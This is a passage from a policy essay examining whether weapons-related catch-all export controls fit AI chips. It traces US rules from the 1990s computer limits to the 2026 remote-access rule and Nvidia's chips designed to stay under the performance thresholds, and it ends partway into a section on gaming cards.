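# How well weapons-related catch-all export controls fit general-purpose AI chips

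## How catch-all controls work and why they were extended to AI chips

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military applications, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most export controls apply to a published list of sensitive items. A catch-all control requires a licence for any item, even an ordinary one that is not on a list, when the seller knows that it will help somebody build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or a missile.

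Since October 2022, BIS has also restricted China's access to AI chips (data-centre processors for training and running AI models) and to the equipment for making the chips, partly through the weapons catch-alls. Supporters of such controls often compare AI chips with enriched uranium. How far the comparison holds depends on what the weapons rules require of sellers and how similar chips are to the goods governments wrote those rules for.

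### Lists, buyers and uses

A list-based control describes an item in technical terms and requires a licence for anything that meets the description, usually depending on the destination. The American list is the Commerce Control List. An end-user control applies to particular buyers, such as those on BIS's Entity List. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip firm that BIS listed for allegedly trying to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation. An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for.

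The weapons catch-alls are end-use controls in Part 744 of the EAR. They exist because the control list leaves out nearly everything. Nilsson (2000), in *"Catch All" Controls*, a speech on behalf of the Commerce Department, said that over 95 per cent of American exports fall under the EAR but do not appear on the list.

Which countries these controls cover depends on the type of weapon. Section 744.2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, applies to every destination except a list of exempt countries. Section 744.3, *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, mainly concerns rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres in countries of missile concern, and rockets and drones of any range that would deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Section 744.4, on chemical and biological weapons, applies to every country, including close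 allies.

### An order for pumps

A hypothetical American firm makes industrial pumps and receives an order for forty of them from a trading company abroad. The Commerce Control List covers certain multiple-seal and seal-less pumps because chemical-weapons makers can use them. The firm's model has a single seal and is not on the list, so it would normally ship without a licence. Section 744.4 requires a licence only if the firm knows that the pumps are going to a chemical weapons programme.

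The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is so or will come about. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. The standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and matches the one in American anti-bribery law, as NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law-school blog, notes. In 2004 the Bureau proposed replacing "high probability" and adding a "reasonable person" standard. The definition in force in August 2026 keeps the old wording, so the test still depends on what the seller was aware of or deliberately avoided learning.

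The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets a seller who sees nothing abnormal rely on the buyer's word without checking it, according to *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*. But suppose this buyer declines the installation service that normally comes with the pumps, names a freight forwarder as the final destination and turns evasive about re-export. These are all on BIS's published list of red flags, so the firm must ask questions. It cannot avoid that duty by telling its sales staff not to discuss end use. BIS calls that self-blinding and usually counts it as an aggravating factor. Managers also cannot plead that only a junior clerk read the emails, because BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company.

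If the buyer replies that the pumps are for a fertiliser plant, and sends a contract and an address that check out, the sale can go ahead. If the address is a defence ministry site and the chemicals in the contract make no sense for fertiliser, the firm probably has knowledge in the legal sense. It then needs a licence, even though a brewery in the same town could buy the same pump without one. If the firm can't resolve its doubts, BIS advises it to drop the sale or send BIS the information it has and wait.

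In missile cases, officials then refuse the licence if the export would make a material contribution to the programme. In nuclear cases, they weigh more factors, including whether the item suits its stated use, whether the buyer has diverted goods before, and whether the importing country puts its nuclear sites under international safeguards.

All this assumes that the seller can notice something. The government often knows more, from intelligence or other companies' licence applications, so the EAR contains a second trigger, the "is informed" notice. BIS can tell a company that a particular export, or any export of specified items to a particular end-user, needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, a weapons programme. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give an individual company such a notice or direct that one be given.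 The notice can be oral if a signed one follows within two working days. According to Nilsson, exporters asked for the procedure after complaining that they did not know which buyers worried the government.

The notice makes the state, rather than the seller, responsible for identifying the risk. It also lowers the factual threshold, since a risk can be unacceptable even if its probability is not high. BIS can also inform everyone at once by amending the regulations. A company that has not been informed must still comply with the ordinary knowledge test.

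If the trading company buys its pumps from a Turkish manufacturer, no American item is involved and sections 744.2 to 744.4 may not apply. Section 744.6, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, covers this case by controlling what people do. An American engineer who installs the Turkish pumps, or an American bank that finances the order, needs a licence if they know that the work may assist the weapons programme. "U.S. persons" includes companies and their foreign branches, and "support" includes shipping, servicing, financing and negotiating. The section also has its own, more loosely worded version of the notice, which lets BIS inform US persons that they need a licence because an activity "could involve" support for a weapons programme. BIS later relied on that phrase for its controls on chipmaking.

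### From Iraq to a general rule

The United States had a catch-all for nuclear uses from the early 1980s. It widened the controls because Iraq had used low-grade dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons. In December 1990 the White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which put worldwide controls on 50 chemicals, required licences for exports that might be related to missiles or to chemical and biological weapons, and set penalties for Americans who knowingly helped such programmes. The regulations followed in March 1991. A statement by the White House (1991) tied them to Saddam Hussein's weapons and described the test as whether exporters "know or are informed" that they are assisting a programme. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024),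 an executive order in November 1994 directed the bureau to continue regulating Americans' personal support for such programmes.

The second motive, which matters more for the comparison with chips, was to offset the loosening of other export controls. The Cold War was ending and Washington was cutting its control lists. Nilsson reported that the government processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Companies could sell far more goods to far more places, but in exchange they had to watch for the few buyers who were building weapons.

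Computer exports were in dispute from the day the initiative began. The White House statement launching it also announced that President Bush had approved several of a group of applications to export high-performance computers to Brazil, India and China, on condition of strict safeguards to keep the machines to peaceful civilian work. The Wisconsin Project's *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq* attacked the decision. It argued that supercomputers were the most powerful tools known for designing nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, and that the Brazilian machine was going to an aircraft company that had helped Iraq with missiles. Both sides accepted that the machine could be used for civilian or weapons work, but they disagreed about whether a promise of peaceful use, with safeguards attached, would offer any protection.

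Europe adopted its own catch-all in Article 4 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (1994). Much as in the United States, an exporter needed an authorisation if the authorities had informed it of a possible weapons use. An exporter that was itself aware of such a use had to notify the authorities, who then decided whether to require an authorisation. Member states could also require exporters to report suspicions. A later regulation replaced this one in 2000.

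### What changed in October 2022

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), introduced the chip controls, only some of which are catch-alls. The restriction on AI chips is list-based. BIS added chips above certain performance limits, and computers containing them, to the Commerce Control List and required a licence to export them to China, whoever the buyer. Most applications faced a presumption of denial. Before that, sellers could generally supply such chips to civilian customers in China, but had to check for military users, weapons programmes and parties on the Entity List. The separate rule on military end use, section 744.21, stayed in Part 744, but it no longer determined whether a listed chip needed a licence for China.

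BIS said it extended the controls because China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector, made it harder to tell which items would serve restricted uses, and so weakened controls that depend on that knowledge. It cited 28 Chinese entities of concern that it had already listed, four of them over supercomputers that it believed were in use for nuclear explosive work and seven over support for China's military or its weapons programmes. These cases are decent evidence that some civilian-looking buyers did military work. But they are little help in estimating what share of ordinary purchases ends up in military use, and justifying a rule that covers a whole country requires some estimate of that share.

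For chipmaking, BIS reached for the weapons provisions directly. It used the "could involve" authority in section 744.6 to inform all US persons that they needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even where they could not determine the precise end use. The rule has since grown to cover Macau and every country in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. In the version in force in August 2026 it comes in three strengths:

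- A US person needs a licence to supply any foreign item that they know will be used in chipmaking at a factory that produces advanced chips.
- For certain categories of equipment and materials, they need one even if they do not know whether the factory's chips are advanced.
- For specified machines they need one regardless of end use or end user.

The first two still require knowledge, but of something different. Where the pump maker had to know about a weapon, the supplier of a chipmaking tool has to know about a factory, which is much easier, and BIS infers the weapon from the factory. The missile catch-all is a partial precedent because it also covers a seller who cannot find out a rocket's range or payload, although that seller still knows that a rocket is involved.

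CSET observed that BIS had treated American help with advanced semiconductors the same way, in law and policy, as help with a nuclear weapon, and left open whether the two belong under one authority. In May 2025, BIS went further and determined that advanced chips could themselves enable weapons of mass destruction, according to WorldECR (2025). Its 2025 and 2026 rules also cover AI training and remote access, which is the use of chips over a network by someone who does not possess them.

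### Denying a weapon, denying a capability

Nonproliferation controls aim to deny a weapon. Civilian users such as breweries may buy pumps freely, and the state intervenes only when a good would enter a weapons programme. The Cold War embargo was meant to hold back the general industrial and military strength of the Soviet bloc. The United States and its allies ran it through CoCom, a committee that coordinated Western export controls until 1994. American controls covered goods that could aid the Soviet Union "directly or indirectly", and the Export Control Act of 1949 made virtually all trade with communist countries subject to restriction, according to International Business-Government Counsellors. CoCom dealt in "strategic goods", while international regimes took up the term "dual-use items" only in 1992, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to *The origin of Annex IV of the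 Regulation 428/2009* (Michel, 2011).

The chip rules are worded like nonproliferation controls but work more like CoCom, the Cold War system for restricting strategic exports to the Communist bloc. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the modelling of nuclear explosions and the simulation of missiles, but also faster military decisions, better logistics, intelligence analysis and the surveillance of citizens, which together amount to the general capability of a modern state. The licence requirement also applies to every buyer in the destination country.

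The AI chip controls resemble CoCom only in part. CoCom covered a vast range of goods, whereas AI chips are a small share of the semiconductor trade. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that they made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. CoCom was also multilateral, while BIS described its 2022 chip control as unilateral and said it would switch to a multilateral one if the international regimes adopted it.

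Success means different things for a nonproliferation control and an embargo on capability. A nonproliferation control fails if the weapons programme gets its pumps, whereas an embargo can succeed partially by causing delay and added cost. An embargo also harms civilian buyers by design. The record of the weapons catch-alls is therefore a poor defence of the chip rules, because those catch-alls left civilian buyers alone.

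### The uranium analogy and its four conditions

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the boldest version of the comparison, urging governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that states have kept weapons of mass destruction rare by restricting their critical physical ingredients, such as fissile material, chemical precursors and dangerous pathogens, and that the equivalent ingredient for AI is computing power. It cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard benchmarks, and a relationship between scale and performance that has held across fifteen orders of magnitude. Chips are also easier to contain than algorithms and data because they are physical objects that have to be shipped. The paper therefore recommends that governments license each sale,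 require notice of every resale or move, and send inspectors to check that chips are where their owners declared them. It also recommends firmware that reports a chip's location and shuts the chip down if it leaves its permitted location.

This is a serious case, and its physical part is the strongest, but two features fit the existing rules badly. First, Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, and hope that China will guard its own chips as Russia guards its fissile material, whereas the American rules are aimed at China. Second, the correlation between computing power and benchmark scores shows that more computing power makes models more capable at nearly everything, which is a reason to expect harmful and harmless uses to be hard to separate. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their firmware measures would not be perfectly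 secure and could only supplement export controls.

Sastry and colleagues had set out the nuclear analogy a year earlier, with more reservations. They list four properties of AI computing power that support it: large installations are detectable, owners can exclude others from the hardware, quantities are easy to measure, and very few firms control the key steps of production. They also identify several differences. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing rather than being the material processed. Chips emit no radiation that port detectors could pick up. Once a developer releases a trained model's weights, anyone can copy them, and a moderately skilled person can then skip the expensive training, whereas published bomb designs have rarely been enough to build a bomb. Enriched uranium also suggests a narrower set of uses than a capable AI model does.

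That last concession does the most damage to the fit with catch-all controls. Uranium comes with a number that hints at its purpose, since power reactors mostly run on fuel enriched to about 5 per cent or less and weapons need far more. The nearest thing for a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), the measure that US rules use. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is roughly how many binary digits each number in the sum takes up. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

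989 × 16 = 15,824

Its TPP is therefore about 15,800. The same chip does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so the formula multiplies by bit length to keep the result nearly the same. TPP measures how much work the chip can do, but no specification sheet shows whether a buyer will use it to answer customers' emails or model a warhead.

For the logic of the weapons catch-alls to justify controls on AI chips, four conditions have to hold.

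1. Harmful use can be told from ordinary use at a bearable cost. A pump at a nerve-agent plant is doing something recognisably different from a pump at a brewery.
2. Sellers can find out which use it is. The knowledge standard and the red flags assume that a buyer's documents, habits and evasions give something away.
3. Regulators can describe the controlled hardware in a way that designers cannot sidestep. A catch-all in its pure form barely needs this, because it reaches unlisted goods, but a rule built on TPP depends on it.
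4. A refused buyer has no equal source. If an equivalent is on sale elsewhere, a refusal costs the exporter a customer and the weapons programme very little.

Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. The weapons rules rely mainly on the seller's knowledge, so they can describe the item loosely. In 2022, BIS decided that this knowledge was no longer reliable in China. The chip controls therefore depend more on the technical description and on the lack of another supplier. They also impose a larger burden, which still has to be bearable, because BIS now refuses some legitimate buyers too.

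## Whether a seller can know what a chip will be used for

The pump maker could hope to learn something about its buyer because a nerve-agent plant and a brewery differ in ways that show up in paperwork. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control, call this property distinguishability, the relative ease of detecting whether a state is pursuing military or civilian activities with a technology. It depends partly on physical properties, such as the size, shape and material that distinguish a warship from a cargo vessel, and partly on how people deploy the technology. In the 1970s, American and Soviet space rockets and missiles drew on the same technology, but the space rockets stood above ground at launch centres while the missiles sat in silos at isolated ranges.

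Their other variable is integration, meaning how widely armies and the civilian economy use a technology. They studied 24 technologies and found that states failed to agree on limits for almost every one that was widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. Inspections intrusive enough to catch cheating would also have revealed too many unrelated secrets.

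Vaynman and Volpe also rate military and civilian nuclear technology as hard to tell apart. States could accept intensive nuclear inspections because the technology is not widely used, so inspectors learn little about anything else. This suggests that AI chips differ from uranium more in how widely they are used than in how ambiguous their use is. The study concerns treaties between states, not a seller's duty to know its customers, but sellers face a similar trade-off. A data-centre operator that read every customer's code and data to rule out military work would soon lose most of its customers.

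### The computers at Arzamas-16

A catch-all can still work for general-purpose hardware if the buyer is conspicuous enough. In the mid-1990s IBM's Moscow-based subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, wanted to sell computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. According to the Justice Department's account in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), the subsidiary began negotiating in early 1995 through a Russian agent, Jet InfoSystems, and knew that the laboratory was responsible for research on nuclear explosives. IBM applied for an American licence for one machine in February 1996. The shipment also needed approval from the German government, which refused in May.

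At about the same time, the subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of the same agent, and arranged for laboratory staff to see a similar computer network at a Japanese government site. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers and related equipment for about $1.5 million. The shipment went through a Dutch freight forwarder and then by truck to Arzamas-16, without a licence, and one of the subsidiary's employees helped install the computers. A seventeenth machine followed in February 1997. On 31 July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts and received the maximum fines of $8.5 million (criminal) and $171,000 (civil). BIS announced that Silicon Graphics, another American computer maker, had also pleaded guilty over 1996 exports to a Russian nuclear laboratory and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines.

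The computers' use was evident from the customer, not from the machines themselves. The subsidiary had told IBM headquarters that they were for oil-field research, according to court papers that Miller (1998) described in the *Washington Post*. That was plausible because oil exploration needs heavy computing. But Arzamas-16 was well known for its nuclear weapons work, and in January 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister said openly that the computers would help keep nuclear weapons safe and reliable. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reports his statement and the two governments' later agreement to end the dispute by moving the 16 machines to a civilian "open computing center".

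The case is good evidence that prosecutors can prove knowledge when a laboratory has a single purpose and the seller has met its staff. It is much weaker evidence that the knowledge standard prevents such exports, since the computers arrived and Russia declined to return them.

### A model that an army adapts later

Suppose instead that a cloud company in Malaysia buys 2,000 H100s and rents them to a software firm headquartered in Shanghai. The firm trains a general language model on text and code, sells access to banks and hospitals, and publishes the weights. A year later, an army research institute downloads the weights and trains the model further, on a few dozen of its own chips, to summarise intelligence reports.

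The chip exporter knew that it was selling to a cloud company. The cloud company knew who its tenant was and how many chips the tenant rented. The software firm knew that its training data contained nothing military. Only the institute knew about the military use, which did not yet exist when the chips were sold. The institute became involved after the expensive training was finished, and it had no dealings with the other three. Nobody lied or behaved oddly, so none of BIS's red flags would have appeared.

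Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Llama, an American model, for intelligence work. Meta publishes Llama's weights, but its terms prohibited military use.

Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, regards AI as a general-purpose technology. On that view, the cloud company's position is typical and Arzamas-16 is the exception. China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it even harder for a seller to know how a chip will be used. Allen read the October 2022 controls as a response to that policy, reasoning that if Beijing will not separate civilian and military industry, Washington can keep chips from the Chinese military only by keeping them from everyone in China.

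The argument is strong, but it would justify banning almost anything. Nearly any Chinese company could supply the army one day, so that possibility doesn't help a regulator choose which sales to stop. It matters how often civilian purchases end in military use.

Chinese military purchasing records are the best public evidence on whether a seller can know what a chip will be used for. In 2022 CSET examined 24 contracts for AI chips that military units and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. It could identify 97 chips, nearly all of them American designs. A larger CSET study in 2025 covered 2,857 AI-related contract notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The winners included 1,560 organisations, among them many private firms and civilian universities.

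So the army has bought American chips, and its suppliers are numerous and often look civilian. The records don't show what share of civilian purchases ends in military use, because they leave out secret contracts and all the chips that civilians bought for themselves. Checks on individual sales would almost never find 97 chips in a trade of that size, but a ban on a whole country burdens a great many civilian buyers for each military one. A supporter of the ban could fairly answer that direct purchases are the wrong thing to count, because in the cloud example the army bought hardly any chips but gained a model trained on somebody else's.

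### From use to headquarters

For years American rules did not cover the Malaysian cloud company's service. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). No chip crossed a border when the tenant in Shanghai received results over the internet.

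BIS's first attempt to close the gap stretched the weapons catch-alls. In its policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) said that a licence requirement may arise when there is "knowledge" that an AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That is an ordinary catch-all. The statement then lists three activities that may trigger it:

- exporting chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau
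- transferring chips already abroad to somebody who will do the same
- giving support, as a US person, to such training

None of the three mentions a weapon. On a strict reading, the sale in Malaysia needs a licence only if the seller knows both that the customer is Chinese and that the model is for a weapons programme or military intelligence, so this sale needs none. On a looser reading, training for a Chinese company is itself a sign of the forbidden use. BIS gave companies a reason to adopt the looser reading by warning that it might put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models that "could support" such uses, even where nobody had broken the rules. A cautious cloud company would probably turn the Shanghai firm away even if its lawyers favoured the strict reading.

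In November 2026 BIS dropped the reference to weapons from the test. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) created section 744.24, which took effect on 19 November. The section requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips when the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The licence requirement still applies to the chips, not the service, so BIS did not have to abandon its older opinions entirely.

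"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. With the H100's figure of 15,824, that comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold at about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips in each. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Running continuously, 758 H100s would supply that many hours in about five months. A tenant willing to wait could therefore stay below the threshold and train a model that was impressive two years ago, but matching today's leading models would take far more chips.

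BIS calls section 744.24 an end-use control. The name partly fits, because the licence depends on what the data centre will do with the chips after the sale. BIS also reviews applications case by case, so it could consider the tenant's purpose at that stage. But unlike the weapons catch-alls, which treat a brewery and a nerve-agent plant differently, section 744.24 imposes the same licence requirement whether the tenant is a Chinese hospital chain or a Chinese missile designer. The supplier has to know where the tenant has its headquarters and how much computing power it will get. That makes the rule closer to an end-user control with a quantity limit, applied to the buyer's customers instead of the buyer. BIS justifies the rule on the grounds that computing power on this scale can train or run advanced models, which could then support weapons design, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

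Under section 744.24, use matters only for the exemption of commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos to show somebody. BIS exempts them because it considers that they do not pose the same threat. The licence requirement covers every other use above the threshold, whereas the weapons catch-alls cover only a few named uses. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the tenant must use the computing power exclusively for recommender systems, and the parties must meet reporting requirements. A social media company may well also develop chatbots on the same kind of chip, so an operator relying on the exemption has to find out what its tenant is running, a difficulty that the headquarters test avoids.

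### What it costs to find out

A seller can find out where a customer is headquartered much more easily than what it intends to do with the chips, but the seller still has to check. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. That can mean tracing a Singapore company's ownership through several layers of shareholders.

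Counting the chips also takes work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or across "linked" ones, which share resources and balance workloads as one. An operator with 400 H100s serving Chinese customers at each of two linked sites is over the limit. The firm advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so it is open to argument whether the chips used by ten small Chinese tenants are counted together.

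The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later rents more than the threshold to Chinese ones, the change needs a licence, even if the present owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". By contrast, the pump maker would not normally be responsible if the buyer changed its plans years later.

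The reach of the older rules is also disputed. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 about sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and the November rule describes the licence requirement for chips for such subsidiaries as existing law. The law firm Morrison Foerster is less certain. BIS had written some of its earlier guidance into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, which left companies unsure what still applied. The firm calls the November rule's assertions about past remote-access deployments "contestable". A supplier that correctly identified its customer's owners in 2025 could still have been wrong about whether that ownership meant a licence was needed.

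BIS's paperwork figures cover little of this. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) estimates that its standard electronic application form takes 29.7 minutes, which may be right for the form but cannot include investigating a tenant's shareholders. The same document postpones until January 2027 a rule extending controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, which also depends on tracing ownership. The US government imposed another duty to trace ownership in the same month as this postponement.

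Sellers facing costs like these tend to pick a cruder test. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in early November that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. This test matches neither military use nor the quantity in section 744.24. A large provider with 40 per cent Chinese revenue would pass even if it rented thousands of chips to Chinese tenants, while a small one with 500 H100s and only Chinese customers would fail even though it is under the government's limit. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that, after the rule came out, Nvidia also warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to legal action. Some lawful business will presumably disappear as a result, even though no official has refused it a licence.

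By contrast, BIS relies on the buyer to check how chips are used when it licenses some sales to China. Its January 2026 conditions, published in the Federal Register, require the receiving company to screen its own customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The American seller therefore depends on the Chinese buyer's honesty.

### Few clusters, and how visible they are

Industry and allied governments had protested the AI Diffusion Rule's effects before BIS dropped it, according to Morrison Foerster. An obvious objection to any licensing scheme that broad is that it burdens buyers regardless of what they use the chips for or how few they have. Section 744.24 answers the objection about small buyers, because it does not cover small clusters. The usual reply to the objection about use is that large clusters are few, expensive and easy to see, so the checks fall on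 a small number of wealthy companies that can afford them.

The biggest sites are easy to detect, because a campus with 100,000 chips needs its own power supply and shows up in satellite pictures. Detection is harder at the size BIS chose. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 95 of them need roughly one megawatt, and a large commercial data centre could house them in a corner of one hall, where nobody outside would notice them. The operator can see their use in its contracts and bills, so a duty on the operator makes more sense than a search by inspectors. That duty could still miss a tenant that rents 700 chips from each of three unconnected companies. The tenant could not easily train one large model across them, but it could run separate experiments or serve users.

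BIS has few people to check how exports are used. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that the bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The November rule gave the bureau more to verify by adding licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-headquartered companies. Visits also reveal less about chips than about some other goods. An officer at a brewery can see that a pump is moving beer, while an officer at a data centre can count servers and compare serial numbers, but the racks look the same whether they are used to recommend shoes or plan an air campaign.

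Location checks built into chips could replace some of those visits. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds puts the chip no more than 500 kilometres away:

200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500

Someone trying to cheat can delay the chip's reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. As long as the chip's key stays secret, timing the replies gives good evidence that a chip licensed for Malaysia has not gone to Shenzhen.

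The Malaysian cloud company would keep passing this check while its tenant in Shanghai trained any model it liked, because the chips never move. An inspector could learn more from the operator's records of chip-hours and network traffic, which can usually distinguish one long training run on hundreds of chips from thousands of short customer queries. But the records would not show whether the finished model would be used to analyze hospital scans or satellite photographs, and the tenant might not have known either during training.

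## Performance thresholds and chips designed to stay below them

A regulator can measure how powerful a chip is even if nobody can tell how a buyer will use it. A control on every buyer in a country needs a performance limit, or it would cover laptops and games consoles too. BIS has to publish its limits so that exporters can follow them, and chip designers can then build to just below them.

### Computer limits in the 1990s

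In the 1990s, the United States already required export licences for computers above a performance limit set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A higher figure meant greater raw speed in principle, but not better performance on a given task, according to GAO's *Export Controls* of September 1998. GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress.

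Presidents revised the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it nearly a thousandfold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The Clinton administration raised it from 2,000 to 85,000 MTOPS in its last year, The Register (2001) reported. The January 2002 revision set it at 190,000 MTOPS for countries such as China, India and Russia.

Faster ordinary machines were one reason, and buyers' ability to link computers together was another. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop a country from combining many weaker, uncontrolled ones. In 2002 the State Department went further and said that linking had made effective control impossible. But an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that linked machines did not match a single powerful one. Both views can be right, depending on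 the task. Linked computers work well for a calculation that splits into independent pieces, but if the pieces constantly exchange results, the computers spend much of their time waiting for them.

The limit rose partly because sellers wanted it to, not only because technology advanced. The White House justified the 2002 increase by predicting that ten companies would soon be selling 32-processor servers of about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO asked the companies and found that by May only Unisys was making one. Commerce had not formally studied availability, because industry had made its case informally. In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with a different formula.

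### The A800 and the H800

Developers train large AI models by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which have to share results at every step. BIS therefore used two tests in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China only if it had processing performance equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used AI chip, had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 GB/s. By November Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power and a link speed of 400 GB/s. It later made the H800 the same way, by cutting the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 GB/s.

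The table uses Nvidia's specifications, with densities calculated from chip areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the others.

| Chip | TPP | TPP per mm² | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Published limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | 2022 and 2023 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | 2023 only |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | 2022 and 2023 |
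| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | 2023 only |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | neither |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | 2022 and 2023 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) updated the limits in October 2023 after learning that chips outside them offered nearly comparable training capability, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

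### Performance density and the H20

The 2023 rule dropped link speed. Companies had complained that the first version was too complex, and one commenter warned that firms would refuse legitimate sales out of caution. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) disagreed about the complexity but simplified the calculations. The replacement test was performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern three-dimensional transistors. A data-centre chip came under the control if it had any of the following:

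- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2

The density threshold stops a designer from avoiding the licence requirement by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia divided an H100 into quarters and sold them separately, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a licence.

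Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, about 1 per cent below the 2,400 line. At that TPP, the density test required a large piece of silicon:

2,368 ÷ 3.2 = 740 mm²

The H20's die measures about 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, but the chip has only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP. The rule therefore made compliance expensive, since Nvidia had to use as much silicon as an H100 needs to make a much slower processor.

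But the rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its stored data, and there the H20 beats the H100. To produce each word or part of a word for a single user, a language model has to read roughly all of its active weights from memory. If those weights take up 70 gigabytes, memory bandwidth caps the speed at:

- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 per second
- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 per second

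Operators usually serve many users at once, which makes fuller use of the processor and shifts the advantage back to the H100. But a chip with about a seventh of an H100's score under BIS's formula can still be better for some of the work of running a model.

### Gaming cards

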